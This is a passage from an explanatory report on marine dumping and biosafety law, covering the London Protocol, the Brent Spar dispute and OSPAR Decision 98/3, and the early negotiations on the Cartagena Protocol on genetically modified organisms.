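The parties had been moving this way for years. *Ocean Dumping*, a legal study of the global and European rules, describes how industry used special ships to burn waste that was too costly to dispose of on land and too toxic to dump. In 1978 the parties brought this practice under the convention, but only set criteria for approving the ships and required governments to consider alternatives on land. In 1988 they resolved to end the burning of noxious liquids at sea by the end of 1994.

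In 1991 the parties adopted Resolution LDC.44(14), agreeing to be guided by a precautionary approach when applying the convention. The resolution changed neither list, but the Protocol's negotiators later copied its definition of precaution almost word for word.

In November 1993, at the meeting where they banned radioactive dumping, the parties also made binding changes that banned burning industrial waste and sewage sludge at sea and phased out the dumping of industrial waste by 31 December 1995. They defined industrial waste broadly, as waste from manufacturing or processing, but exempted six categories, such as dredged material and fish waste. With small changes of wording, those exemptions became the first six entries in the Protocol's list.

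*Ocean Dumping* therefore concludes that reverse listing did not substantially change what states could dump. That seems right for industrial waste, which the amended convention already banned states from dumping, whether or not anyone had studied it. The Protocol went further by banning all incineration at sea and the export of waste for dumping. It also counted storage under the seabed as dumping, which ended most of the argument over burying nuclear waste there.

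### What Article 3 requires without proof

Article 3 of the Protocol requires parties to take appropriate preventative measures when there is "reason to believe" that waste is likely to cause harm, even when there is "no conclusive evidence to prove a causal ...". The IEA Database Project, a collection of environmental treaties, reproduces the Protocol as states adopted it.

Suppose oysters near a dump site are growing deformed shells. Laboratory tests show that a compound in ship paint can cause this, and the mud dumped there contains some of it, but so does a nearby river. In the terms of Section 1, the mechanism is fairly clear but the attribution is not. A government bound by Article 3 cannot wait for proof that the mud caused the damage before taking appropriate action, perhaps by moving the site or refusing the most contaminated loads.

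This is a duty to act, whereas Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only rules out an excuse for delay. The duty is fairly moderate, because it applies only when there is reason to think harm is *likely*, and governments have a lot of room to decide what is appropriate. Article 4, however, shifts the burden of proof by prohibiting the dumping of any unlisted waste, even if nobody has reason to suspect it of causing harm.

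Some negotiators were evidently nervous about the precautionary duty in Article 3. The Protocol lets a state declare, when it joins, that disputes about this duty can go to arbitration only with its consent.

Article 3 also prohibits parties from moving damage from one part of the environment to another. This addresses Britain's earlier objection, raised over radioactive waste, that disposal on land may sometimes be worse. But it fits awkwardly with Article 4, which prevents a government from dumping an unlisted waste at sea even if a comparison with land disposal favours the sea.

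### The materials in Annex 1

The original list had seven entries, and the parties added an eighth in 2006.

| Material | Conditions in the list |
|---|---|
| Dredged material | None specific |
| Sewage sludge | None specific |
| Fish waste | Includes waste from industrial fish processing |
| Ships, platforms and other structures at sea | Owners must first remove floating debris and pollutants as far as possible; the wreck must not seriously obstruct fishing or navigation |
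| Inert, inorganic geological material | Covers things like excavated rock |
| Organic material of natural origin | None specific |
| Bulky items, mainly iron, steel and concrete | Only from places such as isolated small islands with no other practicable option; same cleaning rules as for ships |
| Carbon dioxide from capture plants | Only for storage beneath the seabed |

None of these materials may contain more than trivial radioactivity.

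The status of sewage sludge is less clear than the table suggests. Sustainability Middle East News reported that the parties would consider in October 2022 whether to remove it from the list. IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* still includes it, but the page may be out of date. European parties had also objected, without success, to keeping ships and platforms on the list.

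Dredged material accounts for most dumping. According to *Ocean Dumping*, its share of permits rose from about 70% to 80 or 85% after industrial waste dumping and incineration at sea ended. Ports have to dispose of the mud they dredge, and much of it is only sediment that has shifted along the seabed. However, some of it contains heavy metals that built up over decades from shipyards and factories. Listing therefore only entitles the owner to an assessment under Annex 2 and does not mean the material is safe.

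### A port applies to dump its mud

A hypothetical port wants to deepen its channel and get rid of 400,000 cubic metres of sediment. The figures are invented, but the steps follow Annex 2.

1. *Prevention.* The port applies to the national authority, which first asks where any contamination comes from. Nobody can stop silt from settling in a harbour, so for dredged material the aim is to find and control the sources of pollution, such as a leaking shipyard.
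2. *Alternatives.* The authority must refuse a permit if the port could reuse, recycle or treat the material without undue risk or disproportionate cost. A quarter of the sediment is clean sand, and a builder can use it for a new quay. That leaves 300,000 cubic metres of mud.
3. *Description.* The port samples the mud and reports its composition and toxicity, and how long the contaminants last. If the samples are too poor for a proper assessment, the port may not dump the mud.
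4. *Screening.* Each country keeps an *Action List* of harmful substances, with an upper level for each and usually a lower one. Say that for mercury these are 3 and 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. Most of the mud contains 0.1 and raises little concern. Mud near the shipyard contains 1, so it needs closer study, such as tests on marine animals. A pocket of 20,000 cubic metres contains 5, and the port may not dump it unless some special technique would make it acceptable.
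5. *Site and effects.* The port describes the proposed site, including its currents, animals and fishing grounds. It then states what it expects to happen, in what Annex 2 calls an *impact hypothesis*. Here, the mud will bury animals within 500 metres, they will return within two years, and mercury in local fish will not rise. The authority compares this with disposal on land, and it must drop the sea option if there is too little information to judge the likely effects.
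6. *Decision.* The tests find no effect from the shipyard mud, so the authority permits 280,000 cubic metres and sends the worst 20,000 to a landfill. The permit fixes the site, the method and the monitoring. If mercury in the fish rises after all, the hypothesis was wrong and the authority has grounds to change the permit.

At steps 3 and 5, missing information counts against the applicant, so the port bears the burden of proof even for a listed material. The standard of proof is reasonable, since Annex 2 calls for "reasonably conservative assumptions" about effects rather than the proof of harmlessness that the parties had requested for radioactive waste in 1985. The weak point of Annex 2 is probably the Action List, because each country chooses its own levels and neighbouring countries can treat the same mud differently.

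### A smelter's waste gets no hearing

Australia made a reservation to the phase-out of industrial waste dumping. A zinc smelter in Hobart was dumping jarosite, an iron-rich residue with traces of other metals, off Tasmania, and continued until 1997.

If such a smelter applied under the Protocol, an official would first check whether Annex 1 covers jarosite. The company's best argument would be that jarosite is "inert, inorganic geological material", but it comes from a factory process and its metals can leach. The official would therefore reject the application without consulting the Action List, comparing sea disposal with landfill, or considering 20 years of reassuring measurements.

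Except in an emergency, the company's only option would be to have the parties amend the list. A government would have to propose the change six months ahead, base it on scientific or technical considerations and win two-thirds of the votes.

The rule is easy to administer and hard to evade, since officials don't have to win an argument with the company's experts. But if some unlisted waste were harmless, regulators would be unlikely to find out. One reason given in Section 1 for putting the burden on the proponent was that it encourages research, but a company has little reason to pay for a study if good results can't earn it a permit, or even a hearing.

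### Carbon dioxide under the seabed

In 2006, several governments wanted to capture carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and inject it into rock under the sea. This was illegal because the Protocol treats storage from ships and platforms as dumping, and the negotiators of 1996, who were not thinking about climate policy, had not put carbon dioxide on the list. Norway had been injecting carbon dioxide under the North Sea since 1996, but that gas came from an offshore gas field, and the Protocol exempts waste from producing minerals at sea.

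The parties added carbon dioxide to Annex 1 in November 2006. Changes to the annexes bind each party after 100 days unless that party objects, so the new entry took effect in February 2007, less than a year after the Protocol did.

The parties lifted the prohibition even though injecting carbon dioxide is about as hard to undo as dumping a drum of waste on the abyssal plain. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes injection as effectively irreversible on human timescales and warns that a leak could be impossible to remedy. Unlike radioactive waste, carbon dioxide harms the sea even if it is left in the air, by warming the water and making it more acidic, so keeping the prohibition would not have been the safe choice.

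A country without suitable rock for storing carbon dioxide has to send the gas to a country that has it, but Article 6 bans the export of waste for dumping. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports. Because it changes an article and not an annex, two-thirds of all parties must formally accept it before it takes effect. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) reports 15 of the 37 required acceptances, 16 years after the vote. New members make the target harder to reach because the required number rises with membership, which grew from 47 parties in 2016 to 55.

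The parties worked around this in 2019 by agreeing that states could apply the amendment provisionally if they sent IMO a declaration. Twelve had done so by late 2025, with ten bilateral agreements between them, many involving Norway. Dixon, who attended for IEAGHG, a carbon capture research organisation, credits the arrangement with making Norway's Northern Lights storage project possible.

### Ocean fertilisation and marine geoengineering

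Some companies and scientists proposed scattering iron on the sea to feed plankton, which would absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down when they died. The iron was not on the list, but it was not obviously waste either. The Protocol's definition of dumping excludes placing matter in the sea for a purpose "other than the mere disposal thereof", as long as this is not contrary to the Protocol's aims. The iron is meant to feed plankton, so the reverse list does not clearly apply.

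In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol resolved that states should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a framework for judging what qualifies. Neither was binding, and in 2012 a company still spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the sea off western Canada.

The parties responded in 2013 with an amendment that would make the rule binding and could extend it to other kinds of *marine geoengineering*, meaning deliberate large-scale interventions in the sea, for example to counteract climate change. Under the amendment's Article 6bis, parties must prohibit the activities listed in its Annex 4, unless an activity's entry allows a permit. Fertilisation is the only entry, and it allows permits for research. IMO's description of Annex 4 as a "positive list" of methods, of which only those proven safe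 may proceed, is therefore misleading.

The amendment does not cover techniques that are not listed in Annex 4, so the parties have spent years discussing how to add more. For geoengineering, they had returned to something like the black list of 1972. A likely reason is that dumping is well defined, so states can safely ban all of it and then make exceptions. Geoengineering is less clearly defined, and a general ban might have included seaweed farms or artificial reefs.

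The amendment is not in force. By November 2025, nine states had accepted it, and 37 must do so before it takes effect. The parties disagree about whether they can add techniques to an amendment that is not in force.

In the meantime they have issued statements. In 2022 they picked out four techniques for evaluation:

- adding alkaline material so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide
- sinking seaweed or crop waste
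- covering water with reflective material
- spraying salt into clouds to brighten them

The parties said in IMO's *LC 45 LP 18* (2023) that states should defer all four techniques except for legitimate research. A legal working group had a draft resolution by August 2024, according to the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024). After the 2025 meeting, the parties were still promising to "endeavour to develop" one.

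Companies have moved faster, and Dixon reports that many governments were concerned about the number of private projects that hope to sell carbon credits, which do not necessarily have permits or share their data. Research for profit is a particular problem because, under the amendment's assessment rules, nobody should profit directly from an experiment. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, from the 2025 meeting, shows that the parties had not yet agreed how this applies to a company whose business is selling credits.

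PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that the parties, meeting from 5 to 9 October 2026, adopted assessment frameworks for research on ocean fertilisation, alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking. Applicants must show a scientific purpose, assess the risks and submit to peer review and monitoring, and governments can reopen an assessment when they learn more. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) adds that the frameworks give no general authorisation for commercial projects.

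Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for this case-by-case approach. Columbia Climate School's *New Report* (2026) summarises a US National Academies review, which found that researchers are still uncertain how much carbon they would remove by adding alkalinity to seawater and how this would affect marine life. But the frameworks depend on each government being willing to use them.

Slow amendment kept in place a prohibition on carbon dioxide exports that most of the interested governments wanted to relax, and it has left most geoengineering techniques without a binding rule of their own. Delay can therefore favour caution or work against it, depending on which rule applies in the meantime.

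### Limited membership and a narrow definition

The Protocol required 26 states to join before it took effect on 24 March 2006. IMO's *46th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* (2024) lists 55 parties to the Protocol and 87 to the convention it was meant to replace. The parties set up a group to find out why others have not joined. The United States signed the Protocol in 1998 but has not ratified it.

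The gap in membership probably does limited damage, since the bans of 1993 apply under the convention too. Poor reporting may matter more, because a list of permitted wastes is of limited use if nobody knows what the ships are carrying. *Ocean Dumping*, written soon after the Protocol took effect, found that only a small percentage of the convention's parties had met their duty to report what they permitted.

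The treaty never covered most marine pollution. *Ocean Dumping* cites United Nations experts who estimated that dumping and incineration account for about 10% of the total. Like the radioactive waste ban, the Protocol does not cover discharges from the shore. It also exempts waste from the normal operation of ships and from offshore oil and gas production. Many countries had made clear that they would not ratify the Protocol without the oil and gas exemption.

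Japan relies on the gap for shore discharges when it releases treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Critics argue that the undersea tunnel, which opens about a kilometre offshore, is a man-made structure at sea. Japan's reading seems more natural, but it has an odd result. Releasing the same water from a tanker at the same spot would clearly be dumping. As a party to the Protocol, Japan would have to prohibit it even if it did no harm, because waste water is not in Annex 1.

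## Brent Spar and the ban on sinking North Sea oil installations

The London Protocol lets a government permit the sinking of an old oil platform once its owner has cleaned it. In July 1998, the states around the north-east Atlantic agreed to give up most of that freedom, three years after a dispute over an oil storage buoy, the Brent Spar. Most scientists who examined the plan to sink the buoy expected it to do little harm.

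### Shell's case for the deep Atlantic

The Brent Spar was a floating tank from which tankers loaded oil in Shell's Brent field, north-east of Shetland. *Water and troubled oil* (Rice, 1995), an article by a deep-sea biologist, describes a cylinder about 140 metres high and up to 29 metres wide. It weighed 14,500 tonnes, rather less than a modern cross-Channel ferry, and nearly half of that was iron ore ballast set in concrete. Shell took it out of service in 1991.

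British policy called for the "best practicable environmental option", which meant comparing every feasible method on its environmental effects, safety, engineering and cost. According to The Pop History Dig's *The Brent Spar Fight*, Shell studied 13 options over 30 months, but the main choice was between sinking the buoy and dismantling it on land. One estimate put the cost of sinking it at $19 million (about £12 million at the time), while Shell thought dismantling it would cost about £45 million by either of two methods.

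The Independent's *Disposal options costly and hazardous* explains both methods. In the first, a crew would turn the buoy on its side in deep water, load it onto a barge and break it up onshore. Pressure had ruptured two of its six storage tanks 18 years earlier, so divers would first have to repair the weakened structure. If the buoy still broke apart, it would spill its contents near the coast. In the second, workers would cut slices off the top while the buoy floated upright. Shell could find no sheltered British water deep enough for this and doubted that a foreign government would allow it.

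The comparison therefore favoured disposal at sea on cost and worker safety. Shell could also argue that it posed less of a pollution risk, since an accident inshore would affect fishing grounds. The British government approved a site on the North Feni Ridge, west of Scotland, in more than 2,000 metres of water. FRS, the Scottish fisheries laboratory, says the plan was cleared through the Oslo and Paris Commissions, so other governments had a chance to object before the protests began.

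### The occupation and the boycott

Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy in the spring of 1995. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, opposed the plan, and a call to boycott Shell's petrol stations won support across party lines in Germany, according to DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005). In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1996), Lord Dixon-Smith attributed Shell's retreat to German consumers and, more importantly, to rising violence in Germany.

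On 20 June 1995 Shell announced that it would dispose of the buoy on land. Prime Minister John Major called the company "wimps" (Hacke, 2023). His government still thought sinking the buoy was right, but, as with the seamen's boycott of 1983, it could not carry out its policy without people willing to do the work.

### How much oil was on board

On 16 June, four days before Shell dropped its disposal plan, Greenpeace announced that the buoy held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Its activists had lowered sample containers down the vent pipes that led to the storage tanks, and concluded from the samples that oil filled the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks. They had not allowed for the length of the pipes, and the containers had probably collected oil trapped in the pipes. In September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, apologised to Shell's British chairman. He still maintained that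 stopping the disposal had been right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995).

Shell paid Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian ship certification body, to make an independent inventory, which DNV finished in October 1995. MarineLink reported the last figure in the table, which comes from the eventual dismantling.

| Source of the figure | Oil on board, in tonnes |
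|---|---|
| Shell's original estimate | 53 |
| Greenpeace, June 1995 | 5,500 |
| DNV, October 1995 | 74–103 |
| Found during dismantling | 150 |

Greenpeace's estimate of the oil on board was wrong by a factor of nearly 40, and Shell's by a factor of about three. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995), Shell said it had not allowed for oil rising from the tanks into the pipes above. DNV also investigated a sworn statement, supported by Greenpeace, that someone had hidden barrels of toxic waste on board. It found no such waste, and the witness kept changing his story.

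Shell's worst error may have been its estimate that the buoy held less than 20 grams of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic and very persistent chemicals once common in electrical equipment. The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste* reports that DNV thought small components in the buoy's 250 light fittings could contain up to eight kilograms, 400 times as much. DNV had not yet confirmed this, and workers could easily have removed the parts before sinking the buoy.

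The boycott was already under way when Greenpeace began using the false oil figure on 16 June. Until then, according to The Independent, Greenpeace had relied almost entirely on Shell's own published figures. The false figure may have added to the pressure during the last four days, but the dates do not strongly support the common claim that misinformation won the campaign.

### What the scientists expected

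Rice, who worked at Britain's Institute of Oceanographic Sciences, gave the fullest public defence of the original plan. He accepted that the buoy would kill nearly everything on and in the mud where it landed, mostly tiny worms, over an area of about two football pitches. A cloud of mud would spread further, but most of it would settle within a few hundred metres.

The buoy contained about 14 tonnes each of copper and zinc, and much smaller amounts of more toxic metals. By Rice's figures, the Rhine carried 25 times as much copper and 10,000 times as much mercury into the North Sea every year. Water at that depth takes 200 to 300 years on average to return to the surface, and nobody fishes commercially there. To avoid arguing about the inventory, Rice assumed that Shell had underestimated everything by a factor of four or five. His argument therefore still holds with the 150 tonnes of oil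 that were discovered, but his allowance was far too small to cover DNV's upper figure for PCBs.

The government asked for a second opinion from a group of scientists and engineers convened by the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and chaired by the oceanographer John Shepherd. In May 1996 the group reported that the global effects of sinking such a structure would be very small, roughly those of "the wreckage of a fairly large ship", and that local effects would be noticeable only within a few square kilometres. Rice belonged to the group, so his judgement and the group's are not fully independent.

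The group was much less pleased with how Shell and the government had reached their decision. According to Times Higher Education, the group found that officials and consultants had not understood how much depended on the nature of the deep ocean, and had paid little attention to storms and currents on the seabed. Much of the documentation was classified, so other scientists could not check it. The group stressed that it was neither promoting nor rejecting deep-sea disposal. FRS later wrote that independent experts had confirmed the impact would have been "negligible", a somewhat stronger claim than Shepherd's group made.

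### Precedent, and whether the sea is a place for waste

Scientists largely agreed on how much harm sinking the Brent Spar would do, but agreed less about what might follow. Rice was "less sure" about sinking the about 50 very large structures in the deep waters of the northern North Sea, and wanted to sink the Brent Spar and monitor it before deciding on them. Shepherd's group warned that repeated disposals, each with a small effect, could add up to larger problems, according to the BBC's teletext news service (Ceefax, 1996).

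The area of seabed affected seems a weak reason for concern on its own. If 50 structures each affected five square kilometres, the total would be 250 square kilometres, less than a millionth of the ocean floor. The contents of the structures were a better reason for caution, because the contents of a storage buoy are a poor guide to what is in the tanks of a production platform. According to *Sound bites, science and the Brent Spar*, an analysis of the deep-sea option, Shell said that the Brent Spar was unique in needing this form of disposal and that most installations would go ashore. But if the government accepted that the cheapest option was also the best for the environment, other owners would have a strong reason to commission similar studies.

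Some opponents would have objected to sinking even a perfectly clean buoy because they believed people should not use the ocean as a dump, so no inventory of its contents could have refuted them. The Earl of Selborne, who sat on a Lords committee that favoured keeping the option of sea disposal, took this view more seriously than most of its critics did. He told the Lords that society may legitimately declare some places, such as burial grounds, off limits whatever a risk assessment finds. He did not think the sea should be one of them, because a complete ban on waste would make many ordinary uses of it impossible.

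Secrecy strengthened the opponents' position. The British trade department had treated its discussions with Shell as commercially confidential. Lord Nathan cited a survey in which only 7.6% of people trusted the government's advice on environmental risks and 12.8% trusted advice from companies. A member of the public who could not see the evidence and distrusted both the government and Shell had a fairly good reason to reject their conclusion, even though it was probably correct.

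### Why Britain and Norway gave way

Within days of Shell's reversal, most members of the Oslo Commission agreed to suspend the disposal of installations at sea. Britain and Norway, which had nearly all the large structures, opposed this. Three years later they accepted a permanent ban.

By then sea disposal had lost much of its practical value. A Shell director had said in October 1995 that the company would not propose it for its installations again. In 1996 the Norwegian government insisted that Esso remove its Odin platform completely, although the company wanted to topple it as a reef for fish. Norway had not ruled out sea disposal elsewhere, however (Knott (1996), *Brent spar experience haunts N. Sea platform abandonments*). In Britain, the Labour government elected in 1997 had no need to defend John Major's position. Probably most important, the ban allowed exceptions for the heaviest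 steel and concrete structures, which Britain and Norway most doubted anyone could remove.

The dismantling of the Brent Spar also went better than Shell had feared. Contractors cut it into rings in a Norwegian fjord and used them as the base of a quay near Stavanger. Shell reported 330,000 hours of work without an injury and no pollution of the sea. One job without an accident is weak evidence about a small risk, so this doesn't show that the original risk estimate was wrong. An encyclopedia entry, *Brent Spar*, gives a total cost of about $96 million, five times the estimate for sinking the buoy.

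The industry mainly objected that a general ban prevents a fair comparison. The Lords committee agreed, and its chairman, Lord Craig, asked whether it would not be "perverse" to rule out sea disposal before considering any facts about an installation. Operators put the cost of bringing steel ashore from deep water at £3,000 to £4,000 a tonne. Lord Gregson, another member, was highly suspicious of these figures because salvagers were then proposing to raise sunken U-boats for scrap.

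### Decision 98/3

OSPAR (1998) adopted the ban at Sintra, Portugal, as Decision 98/3, and it took effect on 9 February 1999. The ban is a single sentence that prohibits dumping disused offshore installations or leaving them wholly or partly in place. A government may grant a *derogation*, or exception, if an assessment shows "significant reasons" why disposal at sea is preferable to reuse, recycling or disposal on land.

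| Structure | What a derogation may allow |
|---|---|
| Steel installation of more than 10,000 tonnes, placed before 9 February 1999 | Leaving all or part of the footings, the lowest section of the frame |
| Concrete installation, either floating or held on the seabed by its own weight | Sinking it, or leaving all or part of it |
| Concrete anchor base that obstructs other uses of the sea | Sinking it, or leaving all or part of it |
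| Any other installation | The same, but only after unforeseen damage or a comparable difficulty |

In all three named categories, the owner must remove the *topsides*, the decks and living quarters above the supporting structure. The Brent Spar, a floating steel tank, would have qualified only under the last row, and only if its ruptured tanks had counted as unforeseen damage.

A government that wants to grant a derogation must consult the others:

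1. At least 32 weeks before it plans to decide, it sends its assessment to OSPAR's secretariat, which circulates it.
2. The other parties have 16 weeks to object, and they must support an objection with scientific and technical arguments.
3. The governments concerned then try to settle the dispute. If they cannot, the objector can request a special meeting by week 24, provided at least two other parties support it.
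4. The meeting takes place within six weeks, and observers such as Greenpeace may attend. Afterwards the first government must consider the views expressed there, but it can still issue the permit.

The state that wants an exception to the ban bears the initial burden of proof, and its assessment must use conservative assumptions and include cumulative effects. An objector must then offer technical arguments of its own. A government cannot validly object at this stage simply because it thinks the sea is the wrong place for waste, although that belief was an important reason for the ban.

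The parties also agreed to review the exceptions in 2003 and regularly after that, with the aim of reducing them. They have to seek unanimous support for any reduction, so Britain or Norway can block it and keep the exceptions in place. Under the London Protocol, by contrast, an unlisted waste stays prohibited if the parties deadlock over it.

By November 2021, Britain and Norway had granted ten derogations, and 170 installations in the region had been decommissioned, according to OSPAR (2021). These exceptions have been fairly rare, but they involved some of the largest structures.

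### The Brent platforms

The hardest case came from the oil field that the Brent Spar had served. Shell wanted to leave in place the concrete bases of its Brent Bravo, Charlie and Delta platforms and the steel footings of Brent Alpha, which weigh nearly 26,000 tonnes and rise 55.5 metres from the seabed. WWF (2017) put the concrete at almost a million tonnes. According to Germany's environment ministry (BMU), storage cells in the bases hold about 640,000 cubic metres of oily water and 40,000 cubic metres of contaminated sediment. The Brent Spar had contained about 100 tonnes of sludge. These quantities make the 1995 fear of setting a precedent look more reasonable.

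Shell compared the options by scoring each one on a set of criteria, multiplying the scores by weights and adding them up. This method is transparent, but the weights can decide the result, so two governments could accept the same data and recommend opposite things. In an invented example, removal scores 9 out of 10 on long-term pollution and 3 on worker safety, while leaving the structure scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, leaving it wins by 6.5 to 6. If pollution counts for 60% and safety for 40%, removal wins by 6.6 to 6.2.

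Britain opened the consultation in January 2019, intending to grant the derogations. *Brent Decommissioning Derogation*, an evaluation for the Dutch government, concluded that Shell's assessment probably did not meet the Decision's requirements, and a special meeting followed in October 2019. In July 2020 Britain approved a Shell programme to cut a steel frame 84.5 metres below the surface and leave its footings in place. That depth is consistent with the frame being Brent Alpha's.

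The decision on the concrete bases took longer. Energy Voice's *UK concedes ground on ‘hazardous wastes’ in Shell Brent legs* reports that by April 2023 Britain had agreed with the other parties that the cell contents were hazardous waste and fell under none of the exceptions. Britain told them that the contents would stay only if they could not be removed safely, and denied that it had changed its decision. Shell maintained that more than 300 studies supported leaving the bases and cells in place. Greenpeace produced Shell studies from 2009 that it said showed removing the contents was feasible. *Oil + gas*, a list of programmes from the British offshore regulator OPRED, still showed the three bases as under consideration when its newest approval dated from April 2024.

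Greenpeace told the Lords committee in the 1990s that it could accept disposing of concrete structures at sea if their owners thoroughly decontaminated them first. Its later protests at the Brent field don't necessarily contradict this, because Shell proposed to leave the contamination inside.

### Habitat on old structures, and two claims of bias

Marine life grows on standing platforms. A 2026 review of evidence from 18 countries over 42 years found that old structures can become reef-like habitats that support fish stocks, although their effects depend heavily on age and location. Casey's *Study reveals how offshore structures can help* reports that the review's researchers want Britain to remove most structures but keep selected ones that support important habitats. They object to removal as a default because the long-term effects of decommissioning are poorly understood.

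On this view, a rule that aims for a clear seabed biases assessments against leaving structures in place. The complaint is strongest for smaller steel platforms. A 5,000-tonne platform covered in rare corals would normally have to be removed without any comparison of the alternatives, because it is too light for a derogation. However, some of the abundance of marine life around a working platform may come from the absence of fishing rather than from the platform itself, since ships and trawlers must usually stay 500 metres away. Fishermen also have reason to prefer removal, because a net that snags on underwater remains can capsize a boat.

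OPRED saw a bias in the opposite direction. Its predecessors had let operators compare full removal with several ways of leaving part of a structure, and the regulator suspected that this favoured leaving it. The dispute had escalated in November 2021, when Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the European Union raised concerns about Britain's plan to leave the footings of the Brae Bravo platform. OSPAR's chairman called for a common method, and the parties adopted guidance in June 2024.

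Britain consulted on its own version from 5 September to 14 November 2025. OPRED's *Derogation methodology under OSPAR Decision 98/3, and associated policy changes* (2025) proposes that an operator first present the case for full removal alone, judged on engineering, safety, environmental, social and economic grounds. The operator could compare removal with other options and apply for a derogation only if OPRED found that removal was not reasonably achievable. This may correct the bias that OPRED suspected, but it strengthens the other complaint, because if removal is achievable, nobody has to consider whether leaving the structure would be better for marine life.

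OPRED also proposed to let operators cut many steel structures at the seabed instead of three metres below it, a depth regulators chose in the 1980s to protect fishing gear. This would relax the standard for removal while making exceptions harder to get. It would also weaken a common argument for exceptions. The operator of Brae Bravo, for example, had said that cutting the piles three metres down was unsafe and technically unfeasible.

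The regulator planned to publish final guidance in spring 2026, and in January it was still analysing the responses, according to OPRED's *Decommissioning offshore installations* (2025). OSPAR intends to track whether derogations fall and may reduce or remove the categories by 2028. Offshore Energies UK, the industry's trade body, expects decommissioning of all kinds in British waters to cost £24.7 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to LBC's *Decommissioning spending in North Sea forecast to be almost £25bn to 2035* (2026).

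## The Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000. Unlike the OSPAR ban, which dealt with disused structures, it deals with seeds and grain that farmers were buying in rapidly growing quantities. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000) reports that the area planted with genetically modified (GM) crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. The Protocol lets each importing country decide whether to admit these crops, even if the evidence of harm is incomplete, but does not itself ban any of them.

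### Pollen, caterpillars and the question of process

Most GM crops of the 1990s were herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The insect-resistant plants, called *Bt* crops, carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects.

Ecologists accepted that pollen would carry the new genes to nearby crops and wild relatives, because ordinary crop genes travel the same way. They disagreed about the consequences of this *gene flow*. Herbicide tolerance is little use to a wild plant that nobody sprays, but insect resistance might help it spread. The question mattered most in places like Mexico, where people first domesticated maize and still grow many local varieties.

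They also disagreed about harm to other species. In May 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that they had fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Within four days 44% of the caterpillars died, while none died on leaves with ordinary maize pollen. The experiment showed that the pollen could kill the caterpillars, but it didn't measure how much they would eat near a maize field.

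Regulators also disagreed about whether to regulate the product or the process. From 1986, the official American view was that two plants with the same trait should pose much the same risk, however breeders made them. In 1990, the European Community adopted two directives that applied to anything made by genetic modification. The case for the European approach is that engineers can combine genes from unrelated species, so regulators have less experience to go on. Under this approach, regulators can also choose which plants to examine before they know which ones are risky.

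According to Falkner, negotiators chose the term *living modified organism* (LMO) over the more common "GMO" to defuse this argument. The Protocol's definition draws on both approaches, since an LMO must have a novel combination of genetic material and be made using modern biotechnology. It must also be alive, so the definition covers a soybean but not soybean oil.

Scientists therefore knew of credible ways that genetically modified organisms could cause harm, but had very few measurements of how large that harm might be. As with radioactive waste, nobody had observed damage in the wild that they could try to trace to a cause.

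### From Jakarta to the collapse at Cartagena

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity required its parties to consider whether they needed a protocol on living modified organisms (LMOs), and in Jakarta in November 1995 they decided to negotiate one. *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety (BSWG-6)* (1999), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes the mandate's wording as a compromise. The parties told the working group to focus on movement across borders and to take the precautionary principle into account. Because the protocol was to cover LMOs that "may have" an adverse effect, the negotiators did not have to agree first that GM crops were harmful.

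After five meetings between 1996 and 1998, 13 articles were entirely in brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on. The sixth meeting began in Cartagena, Colombia, on 14 February 1999, and governments planned to adopt the treaty right after it. By then they were arguing mainly about trade. The working group's chair wrote his own text, and the group forwarded it even though more than 50 countries had reservations about it.

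Five groups of countries had formed by the end of the meeting.

| Group | Members | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | A narrow protocol that left the grain trade alone and did not override trade law |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries | Control over all LMOs and products made from them, with attention to health, livelihoods and liability |
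| European Union | Its member states | Precaution in the rules for decisions, and a protocol that trade law did not override |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | A settlement between exporters and importers |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region | Broadly those of the EU, whose final offer they supported |

The groups' interests explain much of their positions. Members of the Miami Group exported GM crops or hoped to. Most developing countries had no rules of their own and little capacity to write any. The EU already had its directives, so a precautionary treaty would require little change and would help it defend them against American complaints. But it agreed with the Miami Group that the treaty should not cover products made from LMOs.

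The United States had never ratified the biodiversity convention and took part only as an observer, although the other governments admitted it to the informal talks. Its delegates held that no deal was better than a bad one. On the final night, the EU offered a package on the open questions, and every group except the Miami Group supported it. Early on 24 February, the governments suspended the meeting without adopting the treaty, though they had agreed to name it after Cartagena.

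### Agreement at Montreal

The talks might have moved to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Canada and Japan proposed a WTO working group on biotechnology. The European Commission's trade representative agreed to one at the WTO's Seattle conference, and EU ministers rebuked him for it. The conference collapsed in December 1999. Governments that wanted a strong protocol could now see that if they failed again to agree on one, the subject might return to the WTO, where free trade was the main objective.

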